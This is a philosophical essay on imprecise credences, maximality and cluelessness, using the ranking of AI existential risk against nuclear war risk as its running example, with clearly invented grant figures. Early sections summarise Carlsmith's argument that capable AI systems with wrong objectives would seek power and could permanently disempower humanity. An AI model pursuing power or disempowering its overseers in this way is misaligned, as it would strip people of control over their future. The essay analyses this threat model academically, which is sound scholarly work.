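# Imprecise credences, incomparability and cluelessness in ranking AI risk against nuclear risk

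## What is compared when AI risk and nuclear risk are ranked

Ranking AI risk against nuclear risk means judging which has the stronger claim on money, research and people's working lives. Governments make that judgement when they set budgets, and graduates make it when they choose between careers. Nuclear war would ruin the regions under attack, and Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note that after a large enough war the rest of the world could struggle to feed itself because of the climatic effect called nuclear winter. The worry about AI is that people will build systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines what he takes to be the core argument for this worry, which is that highly capable AI systems with the wrong objectives would have an incentive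 to gain power, since power helps in pursuing objectives, and humanity could permanently lose power as a result.

### Existential catastrophe and mass death

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The second part of the definition matters for AI because people might go on living for a very long time after AI systems had disempowered them. A war that killed a billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt and their descendants had much the same future as they would have had without it.

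Nuclear war is much more likely than an existential catastrophe resulting from it. *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, a guide to work in the field, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50 per cent and cites estimates of 0.005 to 1 per cent for the existential risk from it. Comparing the chance of nuclear war with the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI therefore means comparing a terrible event that humanity would probably recover from with one that would do permanent damage.

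### From a credence to a ranking

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence that it will occur if the act is performed.

Take a foundation that can afford one of two grants, one for AI safety and one for preventing nuclear war. All the figures are invented. Suppose that 100 trillion people will live in the future if no existential catastrophe happens. The foundation has a credence of 0.02 in an existential catastrophe from AI this century, and it expects the AI grant to remove one part in 100,000 of that risk. For an existential catastrophe from nuclear war its credence is 0.003, and it expects the nuclear grant to remove one part in 10,000. The expected number of lives that each grant saves is then:

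- AI grant: 0.02 × 1/100,000 × 100 trillion = 20 million
- Nuclear grant: 0.003 × 1/10,000 × 100 trillion = 30 million

A foundation that ranks grants by expected value will choose the nuclear grant. Every term in the calculation is a single number, so either one grant has the higher expected value or the two are exactly equal.

### Likelihood, expected loss and the next grant

In this example, AI is nearly seven times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, but the nuclear grant is still the better one. People who call AI "the bigger risk" may mean that an existential catastrophe from AI is more likely, that AI contributes more expected loss (probability multiplied by what would be destroyed), or that one more grant or career devoted to AI risk would do more good. A few more invented figures distinguish these claims. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 30 per cent,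 such a war kills a billion people if it stops short of an existential catastrophe, and either existential catastrophe kills all eight billion people in the world.

| Invented figures for one century | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe | 2% | 0.3% |
| Expected deaths, counting only the present population | 160 million | about 320 million |
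| Expected loss, counting 100 trillion future lives | 2 trillion | 300 billion |
| Share of the risk that the grant removes | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected lives that the grant saves, future lives included | 20 million | 30 million |

The higher-ranked risk changes four times between the top row and the bottom. Much of the public argument about which risk is "bigger" fails to distinguish these rows, and careful authors sometimes come close to doing the same. Baum and colleagues rightly list how much priority nuclear war deserves and which policies best reduce it as separate questions, but they also write that the more likely nuclear war is, the more attention it merits, which is true only if the other rows stay fixed.

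Donors and people choosing careers need the bottom row, which depends on what the next unit of effort changes. Asteroid detection is an example. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, estimate that NASA's first survey of near-Earth objects, which cost $71 million, saved 500 million future lives in expectation for each $100. For the search for the large asteroids that remain, they estimate 300,000 lives per $100. The type of threat is the same, but the return on money has fallen more than a thousandfold because the survey found most of the dangerous objects. Their wider argument may also depend on neglect, since they are unsure whether it would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its output on the best long-term projects. On the nuclear side, *Nuclear weapons problem profile* notes that governments already give the subject close attention while philanthropists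 mostly do not, so a private donor may find opportunities that a ministry would not.

People who disagree wildly about the size of a risk can still agree about how far effort would reduce it. In the workshops behind the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), specialists and experienced forecasters estimated how a crisis might escalate, step by step, to a nuclear strike on a US state. Their probabilities for that outcome differed by many orders of magnitude. The researchers then calculated a "return on risk reduction investment" for each step, which is the percentage fall in the chance of all-out war if that step alone became 1 per cent less likely. The rankings of the steps were similar in all three workshops, with the highest returns at the late steps, just before or after the first nuclear use. The researchers concede that part of this agreement is built into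 the measure, since most routes to all-out war pass through the late steps. Participants also often struggled to name a practical way to make those steps less likely, and without one, a high return in the model is of little use to a donor.

The corresponding number for AI is even less certain. Carlsmith says he does not discuss which interventions would lower the risk or how they compare with work on other issues, so his probability cannot be used to rank AI work above anything else. Greaves and MacAskill do attempt the calculation. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes, an absolute reduction of at least 0.001 percentage points. They call the 0.1 per cent figure highly conservative and say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates.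 Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, says there is no good evidence that projects to prevent extinction in general achieve their ultimate aims, and that none is forthcoming.

### Why the far future enters

The results in the example depend mostly on the 100 trillion future lives. Without them, AI falls behind nuclear war in expected deaths, and the nuclear grant's lead grows from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of about 20.

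An expected 100 trillion future lives is a low figure by the standards of the literature. Thornley's *Summary*, a short account of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, derives it from a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts as long as Earth should stay habitable, about a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century. Greaves and MacAskill use that number only as their most restricted estimate. Their main estimate, which allows for settlement of space and for conscious digital beings, is a trillion trillion. A 50 per cent credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected total, whereas a 1 per cent credence in a much longer and more populous future can multiply it by a hundred.

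The effects of most choices plausibly fade out in expectation, and a large future does not matter to a choice whose effects fade out. Greaves and MacAskill argue that an act can have lasting effects if it shifts the odds between persistent states, which are conditions the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is the obvious case, and they argue that human survival is another. On the restricted estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. Mogensen, who doubts much else in this line of thought, agrees that on any reasonable assignment of probabilities, almost all the difference in expected value between our options comes from their long-term effects.

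All this presupposes an impartial view, which gives a life the same weight whenever it occurs. Greaves and MacAskill begin from a strong version, on which an outcome's value is the total welfare it contains. Many philosophers reject the premise. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, cites eleven works by writers who hold, mainly on moral grounds, that the far future would not dominate our decisions even if it held more people or gave us better chances to help them. Thornley mentions one such position, the person-affecting view, on which making lives good has value but making more good lives does not, so extinction is a much smaller loss.

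That objection applies more to nuclear risk than to AI risk. An existential nuclear catastrophe would destroy value mostly by leaving fewer people, or none. An AI takeover might leave a vast population, perhaps of digital minds, living under a regime whose goals nobody would have chosen. Greaves and MacAskill therefore treat AI as a way of changing how good the future is as well as how large, and Thornley claims that preventing bad future lives matters on every plausible moral view. Someone who gives no weight to the absence of future people may thus keep a long-term reason to work on AI but lose most of the long-term reason to work on nuclear war. The deaths of people now living would then count for more in the comparison, however, and they are a large part of the case for preventing nuclear war. A different objection is that, although the far future matters, we cannot tell which acts improve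 it, a condition philosophers call cluelessness.

### A record on one side, arguments on the other

Estimates of nuclear risk start from history. States have had nuclear weapons for eighty years and have used them in one war. The Carnegie Endowment doubts how much even that case can teach, because Japan did not know in 1945 that such weapons existed and so could not be coerced by the threat of them. The frequency of past events can also differ from the probability of an event in a given year. Baum and colleagues give the example of the Cleveland Indians, who had won two World Series in 114 years, a frequency of 1.8 per cent a year. Bookmakers gave them a 17 per cent chance for 2018 because the team was good that year. Similarly, nuclear war is more likely in a year of high tension between nuclear powers than the historical average suggests.

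Because there have been so few nuclear wars to count, analysts study near misses. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, including the Second World War, and sorted the ways a nuclear war could begin into 14 scenarios. They declined to calculate a probability because specialists dispute how close the incidents came to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander ordered the torpedo readied and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to let him fire. According to other accounts, the submarine never came close to launching it. Hellman applies the methods engineers use on power stations to nuclear deterrence. He notes that crises vary in severity by degree, whereas a cooling pump either works or has failed, so it is often hard to say which of two crises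 was more dangerous. He still thinks an estimate accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude is worth having.

Models of escalation fill some of the gap. The Carnegie Endowment's researchers asked for the probability of each step given the one before, then multiplied the probabilities together. If each of five steps has a 10 per cent probability, the crisis has a 1-in-100,000 chance of ending in all-out war. At 1 per cent each, the chance is 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement about every step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result.

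AI risk estimates also multiply conditional probabilities, but they have no count of past cases to draw on. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each conditional on those before it: (1) by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them; (2) there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems; (3) it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some systems that are deployed do seek power in unintended ways, with serious consequences; (5) the problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Giving each premise a probability of 60 per cent yields a total of a little under 5 per cent, while 70 per cent each yields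 about 12. Carlsmith describes his overall estimate as highly unstable, and it rose from about 5 per cent to more than 10 in thirteen months.

Both evidence and philosophical argument can bear on single links of such a chain. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) is organised around claims close to Carlsmith's premises, such as the claim that AI systems will know that they are AI systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals all have reason to acquire power, do not establish a version strong enough to support the case for catastrophe. A reader persuaded by that paper will sharply lower her estimate of AI risk, although nothing in the world has changed. Estimates of the chance that nuclear war breaks out depend less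 on such argument. But there is no record of a nuclear war that ended humanity's prospects, so estimates of that last step also depend on argument.

Evidence of this kind may not support any exact figure. Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, grants that some evidence seems too unspecific to warrant a precise degree of belief, however clever the person assessing it, although he argues for the opposite conclusion. Other philosophers would represent such a state of mind by a set of probabilities. Mogensen points out that the instruction to maximise expected value then gives no guidance, because it presumes a single assignment of probabilities. In the foundation's case, the nuclear grant has the higher expected value if the credence in an AI catastrophe is 0.02, the AI grant does if it is 0.04, and the two are equal at 0.03. If the evidence doesn't favour either side of 0.03,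 does either grant still rank above the other, and if not, how should the foundation choose?

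## Imprecise credences: what they are and whether they are rational

A foundation whose evidence favours neither side of the 0.03 threshold could pick a number and act on it, but many philosophers deny that it has to. They would say that it has an imprecise credence, which only a set of numbers can represent. Here the set might run from 0.02 to 0.04. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can be in this state, or whether an agent in it has merely failed to make up her mind.

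### The representor

An agent's representor is the set of probability functions that represents her imprecise credences. Each function gives an exact probability to every proposition she has a view about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the representor to a committee whose members have exact but different opinions. The agent believes what the members agree on. If they all think one event is more likely than another, so does she, but if they disagree, she has no view about which is more likely.

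The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any function in the representor assigns it, and the upper probability is the largest. If the upper probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.04, the lower probability of avoiding one is 0.96.

When the agent learns something, she updates each function separately by conditionalisation. The new probability of a catastrophe is the old probability of the catastrophe and the evidence together, divided by the old probability of the evidence. Suppose a representor contains two functions, which give an AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04. A serious accident then happens at an AI laboratory, and both functions treat such an accident as three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The probabilities rise to about 0.058 and 0.111. Both are now above 0.03, so if nothing else changes, the AI grant has the higher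 expected value under each function.

A representor contains more information than the probability intervals derived from it. Suppose one function assigns probability 0.01 to an AI catastrophe and 0.004 to a nuclear one. Another assigns them 0.04 and 0.02, because it treats a century of hostility between great powers as likely, and hostility would raise both risks. The interval for AI runs from 0.01 to 0.04 and the interval for nuclear war from 0.004 to 0.02. These intervals overlap, so they don't settle which catastrophe is more likely, but both functions assign the AI catastrophe a higher probability. A coin of unknown bias is a simpler case. Heads and tails may each have an interval from 0 to 1, but their probabilities sum to 1 under every function, and no function makes two heads in a row more likely than a head on the first toss.

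Precise credences can also combine into an imprecise one. Someone might have a credence of 0.6 that advanced AI systems will be hard to control and 0.7 that companies will deploy them anyway, but no view on how the two are connected. By the laws of probability, she can then conclude only that the chance of both lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Carlsmith avoids this problem by using conditional premises, but he then has to supply a probability for each.

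### Fragile, averaged and unfinished credences

A precise credence that new evidence would easily change can look much like an imprecise one. An agent with precise credences may have a credence of 0.5 in heads both for a coin she knows is fair and for a coin she knows nothing about. If each coin then lands heads, her credence in heads on the next toss stays at 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to two thirds for the unknown coin, assuming she began by treating every bias as equally likely. Philosophers call her credence about the fair coin resilient and her credence about the unknown coin fragile.

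Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, argues that fragility describes deep uncertainty better than imprecision does. He thinks the foundation should state its best guess, admit that the guess is very uncertain, and ask how much further thought would improve it. For some questions, such as which small movements of your hand would prevent a hurricane years from now, further thought doesn't help at all. Others are very hard but not hopeless, and Lewis thinks people spend far too little time on them when a decision depends on the answer. If the foundation has to choose today, he thinks it should follow its best guess, however weakly held. On this account, two grants always have a ranking or are exactly tied, whereas on the imprecise account there may be no ranking, and more thought might never produce one.

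A betting problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg separates the two accounts. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". If they are maximising expected winnings, the first preference requires red to be more likely than blue, and the second requires blue to be more likely than red. No single probability function fits both preferences, however fragile its values. A set of functions in which the probability of blue runs from 0 to two thirds is compatible with preferring known odds, but it yields that preference only when combined with a decision rule. The problem is weaker evidence about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people usually assume, and a rival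 explanation that people distrust whoever is offering the bet.

Not knowing an objective chance is also different from having an imprecise credence. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin to select one of two bent coins, whose chances of heads are 0.1 and 0.9. You don't know which coin it selected, so the chance of heads on that coin's next toss could be either, but your credence in heads should be exactly 0.5. This is a counterexample to the view that a credence should spread over all the chances the evidence leaves open, which Roger White, a critic of imprecise credences, calls the chance grounding thesis. James Joyce, the philosopher whose version of imprecision critics most often attack, also rejects the thesis. A defender of imprecision needs sets of probabilities only where the evidence also doesn't determine how likely each chance is.

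Averaging over models gives a single number too. If one of the foundation's models gives 0.02 and another gives 0.04, and it trusts them equally, it has a precise credence of 0.03. Lewis thinks we can nearly always do something like this. He may consider 5 per cent and 70 per cent both possible as the chance of rain tomorrow, but he also has some impression of which is more reasonable, and a set of probabilities doesn't reflect that impression. One can reply that such impressions are often too rough to determine precise weights. If the foundation can say only that the 0.04 model should get between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight, the average could be anywhere from 0.026 to 0.034, a range that still includes values on both sides of the threshold.

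A person may also have a definite opinion that she has not finished working out, or cannot discover by introspection. Isaac Levi, an early defender of imprecise credences, insisted on distinguishing this from an opinion that remains indefinite even when she knows her own mind perfectly. Both camps can regard an exact credence as an ideal. Defenders of precision think we fall short of it because we lack computing power and self-knowledge, while defenders of imprecision think even a perfect reasoner with only our evidence might fall short of it. If a forecaster says "between 2 and 4 per cent" at the end of a long workshop, we cannot tell from her answer alone whether her opinion is indefinite or she is just too tired to work it out.

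### The case from unspecific evidence

Joyce and Levi argue for imprecise credences from the nature of the evidence, not from human limitations. In passages that Elga quotes, Joyce holds that the spread of values across the whole set reflects indefiniteness in the evidence, and Levi says that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even after clear and cool judgement. Elga rejects their conclusion but gives one of the best examples in its favour. A stranger approaches you in the street and pulls from a bag a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to think of a number for how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste, or of a method for finding one.

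A popular argument for imprecise credences is that they can reflect how much evidence an agent has. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, give the example of an oddly shaped object with sides marked A and B. A precise agent who knows nothing about how it falls may give A a credence of 0.5. If a friend then tells her that it landed on A in half of 500 throws, her credence is still 0.5, although she now knows much more. An imprecise agent could start with a wide set of credences and end with a narrow one. But the precise agent's credence has also become more resilient, meaning that new evidence would change it less. The example shows that a single number doesn't capture how much evidence she has, which Lewis would accept.

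Conflicting evidence is a better reason to use sets. Suppose two equally reliable experts agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their probability functions gives each event a probability of 1/2, but it gives both happening a probability of 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. The average treats the events as connected, which both experts deny. A set that contains both functions preserves the experts' agreement that the events are independent. Levi held that one person can be in conflict with herself in the same way as a group.

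The objection that any exact credence would be arbitrary has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that there is no reason for your credence in a certain amount of global warming to be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. A defender of precision can reply that such a small difference doesn't matter. The strong version concerns differences that do matter. Suppose you know only that the average wait for some kind of disaster is between 1 and 100 years. If you spread your credence evenly over the waiting time, you are about 9 per cent confident that it is less than 10 years. But you could equally describe your ignorance by the yearly rate, which is one divided by the waiting time and lies between 0.01 and 1. If you spread your credence evenly over the rate, you are about 91 per cent confident that the waiting time is less than 10 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this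 style of argument to Jacob Chandler and mentions an example from climate modelling, where ice in clouds can be described by how long it stays up or by how fast it falls.

Defenders of precise credences have two replies. Some say that the choice of description already expresses evidence, so a person who naturally thinks in rates has a reason to spread her credence over rates. Others say that when the evidence doesn't settle on one credence, you may adopt any credence consistent with it. The second reply is coherent but uncomfortable for a foundation, which would have to tell its donors that 0.02 and 0.04 were equally reasonable and that it funded the nuclear grant because it happened to adopt 0.02. In a series of essays from 2025, DiGiovanni extends the complaint to altruism in general. *The Learning Trap*, an essay written against him, summarises his view as being that our understanding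 of long-run consequences is too coarse for us to compare our options.

The argument for imprecise credences requires only that some evidence fails to justify any particular number, not that belief always be exactly as vague as the evidence. I think the toothpaste case would be enough if the only choice were between naming a number and declining to name one. But imprecise credences also have to work as a theory of learning and choice, and most of the objections are about that.

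Carr (2019) notes that precise credences come with elegant and well-understood norms for coherence, learning and preference. Sets of probability functions need new norms for all three. Elga's argument concerns preference, because it is about an imprecise agent who might refuse a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit. The objections below concern learning and accuracy.

### White's coin and dilation

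White's best-known objection is a puzzle about a painted coin. You have no idea whether some proposition X is true. A friend who does know writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the original markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it. It lands with "X" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

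Before you looked, every function in your representor gave heads a probability of 0.5. Now that you see "X" facing up, the coin has landed heads if and only if X is true. So a function that gives X a probability of 0.9 now gives heads 0.9, and one that gives X 0.1 now gives heads 0.1. If your credence in X covered everything from 0 to 1, your credence in heads now does too. When learning something widens a credence like this, philosophers call it dilation. Seeing "Not X" would have widened your credence in heads just as much.

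White finds this absurd, since seeing a sentence whose truth you know nothing about seems to tell you nothing about the toss. He adds that it breaks the reflection principle, the principle that your credence now should match the credence you expect to have later. You knew beforehand that your credence in heads would spread from 0 to 1 whichever side you saw, so by that principle it should not have been 0.5 to begin with.

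The usual reply is that the sentence is irrelevant to the toss only for someone whose credence in X is exactly 0.5. For anyone else it is evidence, and people with different credences in X would rightly change their credence in heads in different directions. Each function in the set, taken alone, also satisfies reflection. For example, the function that assigns heads 0.9 after "X" assigns it 0.1 after "not X", and these average to the original 0.5. The wide intervals after "X" and "not X" look the same, but different sets of functions produce them.

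Dilation looks less strange in cases nearer to the subject. In the example of the accident at the AI laboratory, the two functions might differ on what the accident indicates. On the function that started at 0.02, accidents are a sign of worse to come, and are three times as likely if a catastrophe is on the way as if not. On the function that started at 0.04, accidents are warnings that frighten governments into action, and so are only a third as likely if a catastrophe is on the way. The accident then raises 0.02 to about 0.058 and lowers 0.04 to about 0.014, so the range more than doubles in width. Informed people might respond to such news in this way.

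Dilation still creates problems for imprecise credences. I. J. Good proved, roughly, that free information has positive expected value for an agent with precise credences. Dilation undermines this result to some extent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it has been only partly restored. Dilation also makes the width of an interval a poor measure of how much evidence someone has.

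### Belief inertia

If a representor starts with every probability from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence never narrows it. Suppose you observe something four times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. A function that began at 0.5 moves to 0.8, and one that began at about 0.1 moves to about 0.3. For every number between 0 and 1, some function ends up there, so the interval stays the same. More evidence of the same kind does not help, because some function always began low enough to remain near 0.

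Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard work on imprecise probability, accepts this. He regards complete ignorance as a trivial state from which one shouldn't expect to learn. Susanna Rinard concludes that it is never rational to be in such a state. Someone who starts with a slightly narrower set can learn. If the interval initially runs from 0.1 to 0.9, ten independent observations of the kind just described raise even its lower end above 0.9999.

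Lewis argues that the trouble returns wherever evidence is weak, and the arithmetic supports him. Ten observations that are each only 1.1 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false move an interval of 0.1 to 0.9 to roughly 0.22 to 0.96. His own example is whether distributing anti-malarial bed nets increases population growth. Even if several studies and a systematic review all found that it does, a representor could reasonably include a credence function that gives them so little weight that it stays below 0.5. The evidence will be much weaker on questions such as whether a larger population raises existential risk.

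One repair is a different updating rule, Alpha Cut, which discards credence functions that gave too low a probability to what actually happened. This removes the functions that barely respond to evidence. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, compared Alpha Cut with ordinary imprecise updating and another alternative. They conclude that it has its own problems in representing ignorance, avoiding sets of bets that guarantee a loss, and practical performance.

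Inertia is most damaging to the view that a representor should contain every function the evidence does not exclude. Evidence alone excludes very little, so on that view the sets for AI risk would span nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 and would stay that way. A defender might allow some judgement that goes beyond the evidence, and say that she can rule out 0.9 for an existential catastrophe from AI this century but cannot choose between 0.02 and 0.04. This is plausible, but then her set depends partly on the kind of judgement she said could not justify a precise number.

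### Where the set ends

If 0.03 is too exact for the foundation, a set that stops exactly at 0.04 seems too exact as well. Using a set of sets wouldn't help, because it would have exact boundaries too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical answer that a representor is a model and should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. For example, someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore the moon, but someone predicting tides has to include it, though they can still ignore Venus.

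That answer is fine where the exact boundary makes no difference to the decision. When it does, sets are more sensitive than averages. Suppose every function in the foundation's representor gives an AI catastrophe less than 0.03, so that all of them favour the nuclear grant. If one function at 0.031 is added, they no longer all agree. For a precise agent who averaged over a hundred such functions, one more would hardly change the average. Lewis argues that we have only a vague idea of what our representors contain, and that often an equally reasonable one would change the result from a ranking to no ranking. He concedes that precise agents face the same difficulty when their best guess is close to the threshold, but thinks they face it less often. He also notes that one could give functions degrees of membership in the set. But then it is tempting to average the functions, weighted by degree,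 which would bring back precision.

### Accuracy

Another way to judge credences is by how close they come to the truth. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and 50 per cent scores 0.5 whatever happens. The score is strictly proper, which means someone with a given credence always expects that credence to score better than any other. She therefore has no incentive to report a credence she doesn't hold.

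No single-number score can be strictly proper for imprecise credences. For example, suppose an imprecise credence of 0.2 to 0.8 receives the same penalty whichever answer is true, since it favours neither. A precise credence of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.5 either way. If the imprecise credence's penalty is higher than that, the precise credence is more accurate whatever the truth is. If the penalties are equal, the two are equally accurate. If the imprecise credence's penalty is lower, someone with the precise credence would expect to do better by switching to the imprecise one, so the score is no longer proper for her.

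Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved the general result in 2012. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use it to argue that Joyce cannot keep both of his views, that accuracy is what makes credences rational and that credences should sometimes be imprecise. Defenders have looked for scores with a weaker property, and some have proposed new kinds of score for sets. This work is unfinished, and the result is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks accuracy is all that matters in belief. But it helps the foundation less than one might hope, because showing that some precise credence would be at least as accurate as a set does not show whether that credence is above or below 0.03.

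### Forecasts and simulations

Lewis argues for precision from his experience of forecasting. In December 2017 a public forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the other 27 countries and said 10 per cent. None did, and he scored 0.02, against 0.019 for the median forecaster (lower is better). Across all his questions he averaged about 0.23, against about 0.32 for the median forecaster. He argues that an imprecise forecaster who had done as little research might well have had a range that included a probability above 0.5, in which case she could not have called even a bet at equal odds better than no bet.

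She didn't need to be so timid, because Lewis says he got his 10 per cent mostly from how often such things happen, and the same information would have kept a sensible representor well below 0.5. His better point is that forecasters often have to go beyond past frequencies. When the press reported that President Trump's chief of staff was at risk of losing his job, nobody had a formula for turning the rumour into a probability, but people still tend to become more accurate when they update on news like this.

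Lewis also cites, as a weak consideration, evidence that rounding forecasts into a few bands makes them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Suppose a forecaster says 3 per cent about events that happen 3 per cent of the time. Rounding her forecasts to the middle of three equal bands would change her 3 per cent to about 17 and worsen her expected Brier score from about 0.06 to nearly 0.10. Skilled forecasters evidently know more than a coarse scale can express. But a rounded forecast is still a single number, and a set from 0.02 to 0.04 would have kept most of the information that rounding removed. The evidence therefore counts against wide sets on questions that people can practise on, but much less against using sets at all.

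Radzvilas and colleagues tested precise and imprecise agents in a computer simulation. In each game the agents saw four tosses of a coin of unknown bias and could then bet on the next toss or abstain. The odds varied at random. Each test consisted of 1,000 games with the same coin, whose chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The precise agent, which they call Stan, began by treating every bias as equally likely and maximised expected winnings. The imprecise agents began with a set of probability functions, some leaning towards heads and some towards tails, and used nine decision rules.

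Stan earned significantly more on average. It won consistently when the coin was strongly biased, and with the other coins some imprecise agents matched it but none did better. It was also better at avoiding net losses, which is surprising because people often recommend imprecise credences as the cautious choice. Stan did better because small samples are informative in this game and wide sets of credence functions respond to them slowly. Suppose a coin has landed heads 90 times in 100, and a bet on heads is profitable on average only if the chance of heads is above 0.7. Stan's credence is about 0.89, so it bets. A credence function that started with the equivalent of 50 extra tails is still at about 0.60, and a cautious agent with that function in its set may abstain. Peden and colleagues report that no agent yet tested in this game has beaten Stan.

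The researchers do not take this as a reason to give up imprecise credences, and they acknowledge that a narrower set would perform better but represent ignorance less faithfully. The game also suits Stan because the agents know that the chance of heads never changes and they see thousands of tosses of the same coin, whereas nobody will see more than one existential catastrophe.

*The Learning Trap* (2026) addresses the absence of feedback. Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and its simulations for a competition, and the software engineer who posted it says he reproduced the results. In one simulation, agents could try any of ten interventions of unknown value or choose a safe option worth nothing. Each run lasted 500 steps, with noisy results from whatever the agent tried, and there were 300 runs. A precise agent gained about 661 on average. An imprecise agent that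 chose at random among the options it could not rule out did about as well, gaining about 670. An imprecise agent that took the safe option unless an intervention looked good under every function gained exactly zero, because it never tried an intervention and so never learned.

This need not conflict with Stan's victories, because agents get evidence differently in the two games. Radzvilas and colleagues' agents see the coin tosses whether or not they bet, so they give up only the bet when they abstain. In *The Learning Trap*, agents get evidence only by acting, and choosing at random produces plenty of it. DiGiovanni replied in the comments that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He claims that impartial altruism gives us no reason to favor any intervention over another option, including inaction.

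Another simulation gave agents no feedback. They faced a single choice between two actions with equal and opposite values, and the precise agent acted on a best guess that was uncorrelated with the truth. Over 200,000 trials, it did no better than a coin flip. The essay concedes the point to DiGiovanni, but the lack of correlation made this result inevitable. With a correlation of 0.05, the precise agent would gain about 0.04 per choice on the simulation's scale, and with a correlation of -0.05 it would lose as much.

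The essay's last model is meant to recover an argument for acting. An agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 per step or enter an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar field will either be worth 2 per step or make her lose 50 once, after which she returns to the familiar field. With *T* steps available, entering is better if the chance of a good outcome exceeds 51/(*T* + 51). For 500 steps that is 0.09. An agent whose credence in a good outcome runs from 0.15 to 0.9 should therefore enter, since entering is better on every function in her representor. DiGiovanni replies that we don't know *T*. With 100 steps the threshold is 0.34, and entering is better on only some of the functions. He adds that discovering some new considerations is far easier than discovering all those on which the value of an act depends. The model also assumes that the agent survives her mistakes, which work on existential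 risk cannot assume.

Lewis and DiGiovanni thus disagree about how well quick guesses about the long-run future correlate with what happens, which nobody has measured. Lewis infers from geopolitical forecasts that such guesses are probably a little better than chance, because people reach both by similar reasoning. But those forecasts could be checked within about a year, and no one has checked a guess about how a grant made today will affect the next million years.

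## Decision rules for sets of probabilities: maximality and E-admissibility

An agent with a set of probability functions cannot simply maximise expected value when different functions give different options the highest expected value. She needs a decision rule, which determines the options she may choose from a menu, given her representor. The rules below all reduce to maximising expected value when the representor contains only one function. They differ in how much agreement among the functions they require to exclude an option.

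### Definitions and origins

Let EV(A, P) be the expected value of act A under the probability function P.

- Interval dominance: prefer A to B if and only if the lowest value of EV(A, P), over all functions P in the representor, is higher than the highest value of EV(B, P).
- Maximality: prefer A to B if and only if EV(A, P) > EV(B, P) for every P in the representor.
- E-admissibility: permit A if and only if the representor contains at least one P such that EV(A, P) ≥ EV(B, P) for every option B on the menu.

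Interval dominance and maximality determine when an agent prefers one option to another, and both let her choose any option as long as she prefers no other option to it. Maximality therefore permits A if, for each alternative, A is at least as good under some probability function in her set, though the function may differ from one alternative to the next. E-admissibility is stricter because it requires a single function under which A is at least as good as every alternative.

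Isaac Levi introduced E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974), though Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, also cites a passage that I. J. Good published in 1952. Mogensen calls it the liberal rule. Peter Walley named maximality in his 1991 book, but Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that others had studied it under different names. The idea of a maximal option does not depend on probability. Amartya Sen distinguished the best option on a menu, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which no other option is better than. If a ranking leaves some options incomparable, there may be no best option, but a finite menu always contains a maximal one.

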